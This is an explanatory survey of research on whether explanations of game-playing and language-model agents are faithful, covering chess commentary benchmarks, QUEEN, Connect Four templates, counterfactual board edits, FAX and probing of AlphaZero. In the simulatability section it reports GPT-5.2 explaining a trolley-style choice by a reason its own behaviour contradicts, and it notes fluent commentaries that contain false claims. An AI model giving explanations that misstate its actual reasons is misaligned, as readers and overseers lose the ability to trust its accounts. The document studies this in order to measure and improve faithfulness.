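The test set has 325 items, each a position and a move. Of these, 75 come from a chess textbook and 50 from annotated tournament games. The other 200 come from 100 positions, each used once with the engine's best move and once with a mistake that a human would be likely to make. Hebbar and colleagues published these results in August 2026:

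| Model | False sub-claims, no tools | False sub-claims, with tools | Bad-move score, no tools | Bad-move score, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 22.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 25.4 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 23.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | not tested | 40.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | not tested | 27.6 | not tested |

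The tools in this table are the ones the commentator could use while writing. The judge always had access to them. Gemini's results with tools need to be interpreted with some care, because it used up its allowed tool calls and wrote nothing for about 30% of the items.

The real error rates may be higher. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts. Depending on the player, they agreed with 83% to 94% of the verdicts that a claim was false but only 14% to 57% of the verdicts that a claim was correct, though the sample included few of the latter.

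The bad-move score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines how many of the bad moves the commentary criticised with how many of its criticisms were right. Without an engine, all six models were poor at telling a blunder from a sound move, so a reader could easily get an encouraging reason for a losing move. With an engine, GPT-5.4 recognised bad moves almost perfectly, but it still covered only 44% of the points the experts had made, about the same as without one.

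A language model without chess tools is a poor judge of chess commentary. In an example from Hebbar and colleagues, GCC-Eval, an earlier method that has a language model score the text, gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were false. They then scored 1,948 commentaries with GCC-Eval and their own method. GCC-Eval gave high marks for relevance to 96.9% of the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same share of those in which at least half of the sub-claims were false. Its scores separated fluent models from clumsy ones but did not separate a model's accurate commentaries from its inaccurate ones.

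ACT-Eval tests the board claim, and its bad-move score partly tests the game claim. It tests nothing about an agent, because the commentator receives only a position and a move, with instructions to explain the move as a chess teacher would. If the queen on e4 really did attack the bishop, "The queen attacks the bishop" would pass the check, and so would much of the sentence "White played the queen to e4 to attack the bishop". But no chess tool can check whether White moved for that reason, so even a commentary with no errors would not establish why White moved.

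### QUEEN, a language model that chooses its own moves

The commentators in ACT-Eval explain moves they did not choose. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) introduced QUEEN, which picks a move and explains it in the same piece of text. Because one system does both, a faithful explanation is at least possible.

QUEEN joins two existing networks. One is BT5, a chess network from the Leela Chess Zero project, which represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, and revises them over 15 layers. The other is SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little knowledge of chess. Bhaskar and colleagues added layers to the language model that let it use the chess network's numbers as it produces each word. Early layers of the chess network feed early layers of the language model, and later layers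 feed later ones. Each connection passes through a gate that starts closed and opens during training.

Training had three stages:

1. Learning to read the chess network. The model answered questions with answers a program could compute, first about the current board ("what is on this square?") and then about the board after a series of moves. Only the connecting layers and some new word symbols for pieces and squares changed. On the hardest type of question, the model reached 96% accuracy.
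2. Learning to write explanations. GPT-5.6-Sol, a larger language model, wrote analyses of 15,000 positions. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the 8,602 that recommended a legal and reasonable move, and trained the model to write in the same way.
3. Learning from its own analysis. The model suggested three moves in a position and then analysed the position after each one. Another language model merged the three analyses into a single explanation of why one move was best, and the researchers trained the model on the merged text. They repeated this seven times.

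After the second stage, the model had an Elo rating of 1782. Its ratings after the seven rounds were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so the drop in the fifth round may be noise. On the same scale, from the chess site Lichess, the median grandmaster is rated 2730 and GPT-5.6-Sol is rated 2071. When the researchers replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces, the rating after the second stage was 514, so the model depends on the chess network to choose its moves.

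Bhaskar and colleagues judge explanations by three criteria, which they call accuracy, substantiation and coherence:

| Criterion | Measure | QUEEN | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Elo rating | 2697 | 2071 |
| Substantiation | Predicted lines of play without a mistake, in ordinary positions | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| Coherence: structure | Soundness of the variations discussed, 1 to 5 | 3.51 | 3.51 |
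| Coherence: concepts | Correct use of ideas such as forks and pins, 1 to 5 | 2.76 | 3.61 |
| Coherence: fluency | Clarity and grammar, 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 4.99 |

None of the three scores measures faithfulness. Accuracy and substantiation concern the game claim, since they measure whether the move and the line after it are good. Coherence concerns the board claim and the quality of the writing. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models being compared, scored coherence with the help of Stockfish's analysis. In its scoring guide, a 3 for concepts means that the explanation is generally correct but has serious errors about patterns in the position. QUEEN averaged below 3. It plays far better than the model it learned to write from, but describes its moves less accurately.

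Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether QUEEN simply copies the chess network's preferred move and then attaches a reason. They took 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose the network's favourite in 46.2% of them, another of the network's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. QUEEN therefore does not always copy, but it could still choose its own move first and attach the reason afterwards, which this experiment would not detect.

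The order of the text also does not show whether QUEEN's analysis guides its choice of move. The analysis comes before the line that states the final move, so it could in principle guide the choice. In the paper's examples, however, the analysis first describes the position in general terms, then names the best move, and only then gives the reasons for it.

An alternative version of QUEEN shows that the reasons given for a move can be separate from how it was chosen. For this version, the researchers replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's analyses with templates. The search behind these texts chose moves largely by the scores of Stockfish's neural network, but the templates explained them by changes in king safety, mobility and other hand-written features that the network had not used. The model trained on these texts started at 2115, more than 300 points above the original version, and was still ahead after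 three more rounds.

### Template reasons and players' scores

Even if an explanation is not faithful, it may help the person who reads it. Das and colleagues tested this with their Connect Four templates. They recruited novices online, and 75 finished the study, 15 in each of five groups. Everyone played two practice games and three scored games, watched an expert play three games, and then played three more scored games. The expert was a trained reinforcement learning agent, and so was the participants' opponent. The groups differed only in what they saw alongside the expert's moves:

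| What the group saw | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.039 | 0.222 |
| The move in words | −0.041 | 0.114 |
| The move, with its value and the values of the other moves | −0.104 | 0.346 |
| Template reasons chosen by the board tests | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Template reasons chosen by the learned retrieval model | 0.215 | 0.194 |

The group with retrieved reasons improved significantly more than each of the first three groups. It did about as well as the group whose reasons came directly from the board tests, so the retrieval model's occasional mistakes did no obvious harm. The small fall in the group that saw the agent's values could easily be due to chance with 15 people.

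The score needs a closer look, because Das and colleagues took it from the rewards they had used to train their agent. For a game in which the participant makes $N$ moves, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(s_n,a_n)$$

where $R$ again gives 10 points for a win, 5 for a block, and 1 for an open three or a central move, the same features that the templates mention. A participant who reads "because it provides center dominance" several times and then plays in the centre more often will get a higher score, whether or not this leads to more wins.

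In a game of ten moves, two extra central moves or open threes add 0.2 to the score, which is nearly the whole improvement, while a win would add 1.0. Das and colleagues report the scores but not how many games each group won, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from wins or smaller rewards. Since the opponent was a well-trained agent, novices probably did not win often, and much of the improvement may have come from the smaller rewards. Weaker play can even score higher, because someone who lets the opponent build a threat and then blocks it earns 5 points, while someone who prevents the threat two moves earlier may earn nothing.

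The other groups never saw these features named, so the study shows that people who read about certain features then score better on those features in their play. Blocking wins is useful in Connect Four, but higher scores on these features are weaker evidence of better play than more wins would be.

The study offers little evidence about whether the explanations help people understand the agent. Das and colleagues present their explanations as a way to improve people's understanding of an agent's decisions, but they never asked participants to predict the agent's moves and, to avoid bias, did not tell them that the expert was an agent. Only the group that saw the agent's values received information about it beyond its moves, and that group did not improve. This result does not show that the values were uninformative about the agent, since a novice can learn that column 4 is worth more than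 column 5 and still not know what to look for in the next game.

Participants' own impressions did not show whether an explanation had helped. All five groups tended to agree that their play had improved. All four groups that received some kind of explanation also tended to agree that it had helped them understand the game, including the group that saw only a description of each move in words.

A parallel study with 105 people and Lunar Lander shows that the amount of detail matters too. Its score also came from the agent's training rewards. Template reasons that listed every feature did not help, with an average change in score of −0.043 against −0.051 for no explanation. When the researchers removed the less urgent features and combined repeated steps into one sentence, the average change was 0.156.

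### Predicting what the agent will do next

Researchers can test whether people understand an agent by having them read an explanation and then predict the agent's moves in new positions. How well people can do this is called simulatability. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend such tests because ratings measure only what people think of an explanation. They also warn that a person's score on a task can rise without any explanation, and that an agent's next move may be easy to guess.

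*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) shows that both problems affect board games. Its 86 participants watched an agent play four in a row on a board of 36 squares, where a piece can go on any empty square. The agent's network estimated the chances of a win, loss and draw for every square. Three kinds of chart displayed scores based on these estimates, either over time, on the board, or ranked from best to worst. Each of eight groups saw a different combination of charts, with one group seeing none, and everyone predicted four of the agent's moves.

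Ten people predicted the first move correctly, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. The fourth move won the game, so people could predict it knowing only that the agent played to win. The groups did not differ significantly.

Marking each prediction as right or wrong discards a lot of information, so Koujalgi and colleagues also gave partial credit, based on how many places separated the predicted square from the agent's choice in the agent's ranking. Someone who picked the agent's second choice would be one place off. In the second prediction, for instance, 62% of participants chose the same wrong square, which the agent had ranked among its top four.

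By this measure, only two groups differed, and only in the first prediction. People who saw the board chart and the best-to-worst chart together were off by 15.4 places on average, compared with 10.6 for people who saw no charts. This was the only significant result among several tests, and barely so (p = 0.04), so it is weak evidence that the charts did harm, and there is no evidence that they helped. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which 124 people predicted which of four targets a reinforcement learning agent would choose, and again found no significant difference between explanations.

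These charts came from the agent's own estimates, so they were closer to its computation than any template reason. People still could not use them to predict its moves, perhaps because they could not find a rule to apply in 36 changing numbers. An explanation can therefore be faithful in what it shows without helping people predict what the agent will do.

Zhang and colleagues had more success in their search-and-rescue task. Their 29 participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the language model's wording of the tree path as with no explanation, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to 80%. They were about 18 times as high as with a template's wording of the path, which suggests that the template version made predictions worse than no explanation did. Explanations written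 by a human expert did not lead to significantly better predictions than the language model's.

This is the best evidence here that fluent wording can support the prediction claim. But the task was easier than a board game, because the agents followed a few simple strategies that fit into a sentence and the language model had a fitted tree to work from. A network that plays chess or Connect Four may have no strategy that can be described so briefly.

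Correctly predicting an agent's next action also does not show that the reason given for it is right, because an agent that walks east will often take another step east, whatever it is looking for. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), which tests a similar method, describes cases in which a language model predicted an agent's actions correctly but misidentified the reason for them. In the later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, when GPT-4 had no information about the agent's behaviour and the agent was exploring rooms some distance away, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 65% of cases but gave a correct reason in only 25%.

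### Explanations as teaching

Zhang and colleagues argue that "an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be *useful*", and that this depends on who it is for. People get along with pets and each other using rough ideas of what others want, even though these ideas are often wrong in detail.

Teaching may not require even this much. A chess coach can explain to a pupil why a grandmaster's move is strong without knowing what the grandmaster was thinking. The pupil wants to play better, so the reason has to be true of the board and good in the game, and it should apply to other positions. It need not be how the grandmaster, or an engine, found the move. Das and colleagues suggest using their explanations as a teaching tool, and their study suits that purpose much better than it suits claims about understanding an agent. Engines already play better than any human, so a system that turned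 their moves into sound lessons would be valuable even if it never described how an engine works.

This defence depends on labelling the explanation honestly. "Column 4 is a good move here because it blocks a win" teaches the reader about Connect Four, whereas "The agent played column 4 because it blocks a win" is a claim about the agent, which a reader may use to decide whether to trust it in another position. The same board test can produce both sentences, but only the second needs evidence about the agent. Participants in the Frogger study rated how well a rationale explained "why the agent behaved as it did", although the researchers knew that it did not describe the agent's decision process. Participants could not answer that question, but they could have answered one that labelled the rationale differently.

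Explanations meant as lessons still need to be accurate about the game. A commentary in which a fifth of the statements are false is poor teaching, and novices are the least able to notice the errors. Researchers who defend explanations as lessons would also need to show that people learn from them, preferably by counting wins against opponents of known strength. Hebbar and colleagues did not test whether accurate commentary improves anyone's chess.

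## Editing the position to test a stated reason

The explanation "Column 4, because it blocks a win" suggests that the agent might have played elsewhere if there had been nothing to block. An experimenter can test this by removing the threat and running the policy on the edited position. The test uses the policy's move in the edited position, which a template never uses, so it can give different results for two policies that both chose column 4 in the original.

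*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to models that drive cars and describe their reasons in words. If a model says it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when someone edits the tree out of the camera image.

Researchers have often skipped this step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and only two of those experiments changed what was on the screen. Some claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. A reason like "it blocks a win" is easier to test because an experimenter can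 remove the threat.

### Two edits of position A

In position A, O holds the bottom cells of columns 1, 2 and 3, so the only block is column 4, which is also the middle column. To separate the two reasons, an experimenter needs a position with no threat and another with a threat away from the centre.

Position B moves O's disc from the bottom of column 3 to the top of column 7:

```
row 2   X X . . . . O
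row 1   O O . . . . X
        1 2 3 4 5 6 7
```

O no longer threatens to win, but column 4 is still in the middle. In position C, O threatens to complete a stack at the edge of the board:

```
row 3   O . . . . . .
row 2   O X . . . . .
row 1   O X . . . . X
        1 2 3 4 5 6 7
```

X must play column 1 or lose on O's next turn. As in position A, each side has three discs, it is X's turn, and X cannot win on this move.

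The template of Das and colleagues would give only the centre as a reason for column 4 in position B, and only the block as a reason for column 1 in position C. It would give the same reasons for any policy that made those moves, so the evidence has to come from the moves. The table shows what a policy that chose column 4 in position A might play in B and C. All of these moves are hypothetical.

| Move in B | Move in C | What the moves suggest about column 4 in A |
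|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Either reason could have been enough. The policy blocks even when this means giving up the centre. |
| Not 4 | 1 | The threat probably decided the move, since the centre was not enough in B. |
| 4 | 4 | The centre probably decided the move. The policy ignored the threat in C and will lose. |
| Not 4 | 4 | Neither reason explains all three moves. The policy may respond to something else. |
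| Any | Neither 1 nor 4 | The policy does not reliably block. If it played column 2 in C, it may like making three in a row. |

These conclusions are tentative, partly because position C differs from A in more than where the threat is. O's line is a row in A and a stack in C. A policy that detects rows but not stacks could play column 4 in all three positions and still have chosen it in A because of the threat.

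Another position would help to check this. O has the bottom cells of columns 2, 3 and 4, and X has the bottom cells of columns 5 and 7 and the cell above O's disc in column 2. O threatens to complete a row by playing in column 1. A policy that blocks this threat but not the one in C probably responds to rows and overlooks stacks.

If the policy plays a different column in B, the choice of column also matters. Column 3 would stop O from extending its pair along the bottom row. This is not a block under the template's definition, but a player might call it one.

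If the agent uses search, the experimenter has to repeat the search on the edited position with the same settings. Running only the network would test a different decision process from the one that produced the original move.

### How often a feature makes a difference

Results from a few positions are weak evidence, since even a random player blocks in position C one time in seven. Over many positions, an experimenter can measure two rates.

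The removal rate is how often taking a feature away changes the policy's move. Let $D$ be a set of positions in which the policy $\pi$ chose a move with the feature. For each position $s$ in $D$, let $s^-$ be an edited version in which the same move is still legal but no longer has the feature. Then

$$R_{\text{remove}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\mathbb{1}\{\pi(s^-) \neq \pi(s)\}$$

The adding rate is how often giving a move the feature leads the policy to play it. Let $E$ be a set of pairs, each made up of a position $s$ and a legal move $a$ that lacks the feature and that the policy does not choose. Let $s^+$ be an edited version in which $a$ has the feature. Then

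$$R_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(s,a) \in E}\mathbb{1}\{\pi(s^+) = a\}$$

Similar measures exist for other kinds of model. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines a feature's necessity much like the removal rate, as how often changing only that feature changes the output. It measures sufficiency by keeping the feature fixed and varying everything else. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) instead defines necessity as how often the feature is present when the outcome occurs.

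*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) shows that if a yes-or-no attribute has a causal effect on a decision, at least one of its necessity and sufficiency scores must be above zero. The other can be zero, so measuring only one score could miss the effect.

Both rates need a baseline, because some policies change their move after almost any edit. A control edit moves a disc without creating or removing a threat. Suppose an experimenter finds 200 positions in which an invented policy blocked a win, and another 300 in which moving one disc would create a threat:

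| Test | Edit to the threat | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, block in column 4: the move changes | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Removal, block in another column: the move changes | 140 of 150 (93%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Removal, all positions: the move changes | 150 of 200 (75%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Adding: the policy plays the blocking move | 270 of 300 (90%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |

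Overall, removing a threat changes the move 55 percentage points more often than a control edit does, and adding one usually leads to a block, so threats clearly affect this policy's moves. But when the threat is in column 4, removing it has no more effect than a control edit. Someone who tested only positions like A might conclude that threats don't affect the policy's moves, when the policy may also favour the centre.

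Even high rates would not show how the policy uses the threat. A program that looks up every result in Böck's table would block almost every added threat without testing for one. Similarly, Foutter and colleagues point out that a driving model that acts on its stated reasons must pass their consistency checks, but a model that passes may have computed its action without using those reasons. Position edits can show that a move depends on certain discs, but researchers have to change the network's internal activity to find out how it gets from those discs to the move.

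### When the move stays the same

A policy can have several reasons for a move, each sufficient by itself. The feature-based policy from earlier has a weight of 2 for blocking and 0.5 for the centre. In position A, it gives column 4 a probability of 67%. In position B, this falls to 22%, but column 4 is still the most likely move because the other six columns have neither feature. Someone who recorded only the top move would see no change, although the threat accounted for most of the probability in position A.

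Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the same problem in lending. If a credit model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither seems to matter. Testing one factor at a time can also overstate the factors' effect. In another example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to the risk score only when they occur together. Correcting either removes all 4 points, so separate tests would attribute 8 points to the two factors.

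Recording probabilities does not help if a back-up reason produces the same move. Suppose a program blocks whenever there is a threat and otherwise takes the centre. It plays column 4 with certainty in both A and B, but it follows the blocking rule in A and the centre rule in B. Removing the threat therefore changes nothing an experimenter can observe, even though the threat was the reason for the move in A. Position C helps because the two rules recommend different columns there.

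Removing the threat and the centre together would also help, but column 4 is the middle column however the position is edited. An experimenter can only move the threat elsewhere or fill column 4, and filling it makes the original move illegal.

### Edits that change too much

The simplest way to eliminate the threat in position A would be to remove O's disc from the bottom of column 3. That would leave three X discs and two O discs with X to move, which cannot happen in a real game because X moved first. Removing a disc from under another would leave the upper one unsupported. Such boards never appear in a network's training, so its moves there may be weak evidence of how it normally plays. Some networks, including AlphaZero's, also take earlier positions as input, and the experimenter has to make these consistent with the edit.

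Atrey and colleagues avoided impossible screens by editing the game itself and using it to generate the new screen. But even a legal edit can change more than the experimenter intended. They call such an edit a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causation.

The change from A to B, for example, removes a reason to play column 3 as well as the threat in column 4. In A, X could make three in a row by playing column 3 on top of O's disc, but in B that disc is gone. Swapping the discs at the bottom of columns 1 and 7 would also remove the threat. X could then still make three in a row in column 3, but could now also make a stack of three in column 1. If the policy makes the same move after both edits, their side effects are a less likely explanation because they differ.

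In chess, removing a piece can change the value of every move. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, removed pieces one at a time and looked at how the agent's move values changed. In one position, removing White's queen lowered the values of all White's moves by similar amounts, although the queen had nothing to do with the tactic behind the chosen move. Puri and colleagues therefore measure the chosen move $\hat a$ relative to the others:

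$$P_s = \frac{1}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a) - Q(s,\hat a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P_s - P_{s'}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's value for move $a$, and $s'$ is the position without the piece. The sums include only moves that are legal in both positions. Subtracting the same amount from every value leaves the differences in the formula unchanged, so the queen gets a low score. A second term $K$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the removal changes how the other moves compare with each other. The final score is

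$$\frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

which is high only if both terms are. With $\Delta p = 0.4$, for example, the score is 0.53 if $K = 0.8$ but only 0.16 if $K = 0.1$.

Puri and colleagues compared this score with the pieces that three strong players had marked as important in 100 chess puzzles, and it matched their choices better than earlier methods did. However, the players marked what mattered for finding the correct move, so agreement with them is evidence that the score is plausible rather than faithful to the agent's reasoning.

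Control edits can show whether an effect is specific to the stated reason. In a Super Mario Bros. example from *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), removing a brick wall changed the agent's action from an ordinary jump to an accelerated one, but removing the ground behind Mario did not change it. If both edits had changed the action, there would be less reason to think that the wall in particular mattered.

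Symmetry provides another control. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) swap the two players or the two halves of the map and check whether an agent's predictions flip correctly. In Connect Four, a policy that plays column 1 in position C should play column 7 in its mirror image. If it doesn't, the explanation "it blocks a win" suggests a more general rule than the policy follows.

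Edits can also reveal influences that no sensible template would mention. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, Atrey and colleagues altered the score displayed on the screen. The agent then earned fewer points, usually because it died early. It apparently relied on the displayed score, perhaps because the score indicated its progress along a memorised route.

### FAX: testing explanations claim by claim

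Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this kind of test for explanations written by a language model. They trained three policies with different rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Diamond Seeker earned extra reward for progress towards finding diamonds, Item Hoarder earned extra for carrying more items, and Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters.

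In the FAX method, a language model gathers information about a policy's decision and drafts an explanation. The model then splits the draft into claims and plans up to three tests for each doubtful one. In a typical test, it edits the game state, which has 104 named features, and runs the policy on the result. For example, the draft explanation might be that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. The language model can remove the iron from the game state and check whether the policy still makes the pickaxe.

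Each test can support a claim, refute it or leave it undecided. The claim should count as undecided if the edit creates an impossible state or changes several things at once. In the final explanation, the language model keeps supported claims, drops or rewrites refuted ones, and leaves out undecided ones or marks them as uncertain.

To compare methods, Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a set of 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question, such as why the policy collects wood or when it will attack a monster. They used the language model Qwen3-32B both to write the explanations and to evaluate them. The evaluator derives five predictions from each explanation. If the explanation is that the agent attacks because its health is high, the evaluator might lower the agent's health and predict that it will move away. A program then runs the policy on the edited state.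 The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actions.

| Method | Faithfulness | Faithfulness on "why" questions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Language model free to use the tools | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| FAX without tests of claims | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
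| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

On its own, the language model wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them were right. Access to tools barely helped until the model had to test its claims. General reflection, in which the model reconsidered its draft without running the policy, did not help. When Kim and colleagues rescored the same drafts after each treatment, scores were 0.22 higher after testing than after reflection (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28), and testing did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

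A prediction can fail even when the explanation is accurate, because the evaluator may misread it or propose a bad edit, so the score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements in the explanations were true. With a smaller language model as evaluator, FAX's score fell to 0.28, though FAX still ranked first. The score also does not measure how much an explanation leaves out. The evaluator bases its tests on the explanation, so a few simple claims may lead to easier tests than a description of a whole strategy.

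FAX may also have an advantage because its explanations can include what the policy did after an edit, and the evaluator may then propose a very similar edit. In a separate experiment with tables of data, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they describe no such correction for Crafter. They also did not compare FAX with a system that ran the policy as many extra times without aiming the runs at particular claims. The comparison with reflection shows that running the policy helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the right tests.

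The experiment with tabular data shows why the choice of task matters. On familiar problems such as predicting diabetes, where random predictions would score about 0.5, the plain language model scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The plain model could guess what a sensible classifier would do, much as anyone who knows Connect Four can guess that a good agent will block. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. The plain model's score fell to 0.60 in the paper's table (0.68 in its text), while FAX scored 0.71.

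Kim and colleagues also show two policies that chose the same action in the same state but followed different rules. FAX explained the two differently, which a template could not do.

### Simulatability with and without an explanation

The FAX score is a form of simulatability, with a language model in place of a human reader. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) traces the approach to Hase and Bansal (2020), who judged explanations by whether they helped users predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Unlike a surrogate's fidelity, simulatability also depends on what the reader understands and already knows.

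To separate the explanation's contribution from the reader's knowledge, an experimenter can measure predictions with and without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because it corrects 30% of the mistakes. A negative gain means that the explanation misled the reader.

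Mayne and colleagues used this measure to test whether language models can explain their own answers. They asked 18 models questions about health, business and ethics, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted the explaining model's answer to a question that differed in at most two details. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote them.

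Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

These results do not apply to a template that explains a separate policy. The language models explained their own answers, so they may have had information about how they reached those answers. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that self-knowledge contributes a little. Most of the gain remained, perhaps because language models often use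 similar reasons.

A template has no self-knowledge. It might help a novice by pointing out a threat, so that the novice correctly predicts that a strong agent will block elsewhere, but it should not improve the predictions of a reader who can already work out which features are present on the board. The findings are more relevant to a system like QUEEN, which explains moves it chose itself, though QUEEN would need its own test.

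### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Even researchers who agree to test explanations against a model's behaviour can reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation. Shanklin and colleagues show this for three established measures:

- Infidelity checks whether the importance an explanation gives to each feature matches the change in the model's score when that feature changes. Lower is better.
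- Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation names and measures how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the named features and measures how far the score falls. Higher is better.

In their example, a model has four features and gives an input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and each names the two that it ranks highest:

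| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best (in bold). The explanation in the top row exactly matches the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only features 1 and 2 lowers the score from 20 to 1, so this explanation has the worst sufficiency. It also has the worst comprehensiveness, because features 3 and 4 still produce a score of 6 without features 1 and 2.

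None of the measures is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation that names some features is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. Researchers also have to decide which changes to test and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues propose justifying these choices by the explanation's purpose. For example, a notice explaining why a lender refused a loan is meant to show where the applicant fell short, so it should compare the applicant with people who only just qualified.

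"Because it blocks a win" is ambiguous in the same way. For the program that blocks if it can and otherwise takes the centre, this explanation fails the removal test in position A, because the program still plays column 4 in B. But the program blocks every threat an experimenter adds. The explanation is therefore false if "because" means that the program would otherwise have played elsewhere, but true if it means that a threat is enough to make the program block. An explainer that ran both tests could avoid the ambiguity by printing the results: "It plays column 4 here with or without the threat, and it also blocks threats in other columns."

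## What the network's internal activity shows

Two networks can respond the same way to every edit to a position and still choose their moves differently, so researchers have to examine their internal activity to tell them apart. As a network processes a position, each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called activations. AlphaZero's chess network produces 16,384 activations at each of its 20 main layers. None is labeled, so researchers need one experiment to find out whether some combination of them corresponds to a threat, and another to find out whether that combination affects the move.

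### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that reads a board feature from a network's activations. To train one for "the opponent threatens to win next turn" in Connect Four, a researcher would run the network on thousands of positions, save the activations of one layer, and label each position by testing the board. The probe then learns a weight for each activation, while the network's own weights stay fixed. A simple probe computes

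$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researcher reads this number as the probability that the feature holds, and measures the probe's accuracy on new positions.

A powerful enough probe could reach high accuracy by computing the feature itself, because the network's input contains the whole board. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with controls, such as the same kind of probe trained on the raw board or on a network with random weights. If a probe detects threats with 95% accuracy in the trained network and 93% in the random one, training has done little to make threats easier to detect.

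In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for many human chess concepts at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. Some concepts came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and the researchers programmed another 116, including forks and pins. They trained each probe on about 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, and penalized its weights so that it used only a small share of the activations.

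Probes could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Using the activity after ten layers, a probe could predict more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score for a position. Probes began to predict many concepts more accurately about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, around the time AlphaZero's opening play also changed quickly.

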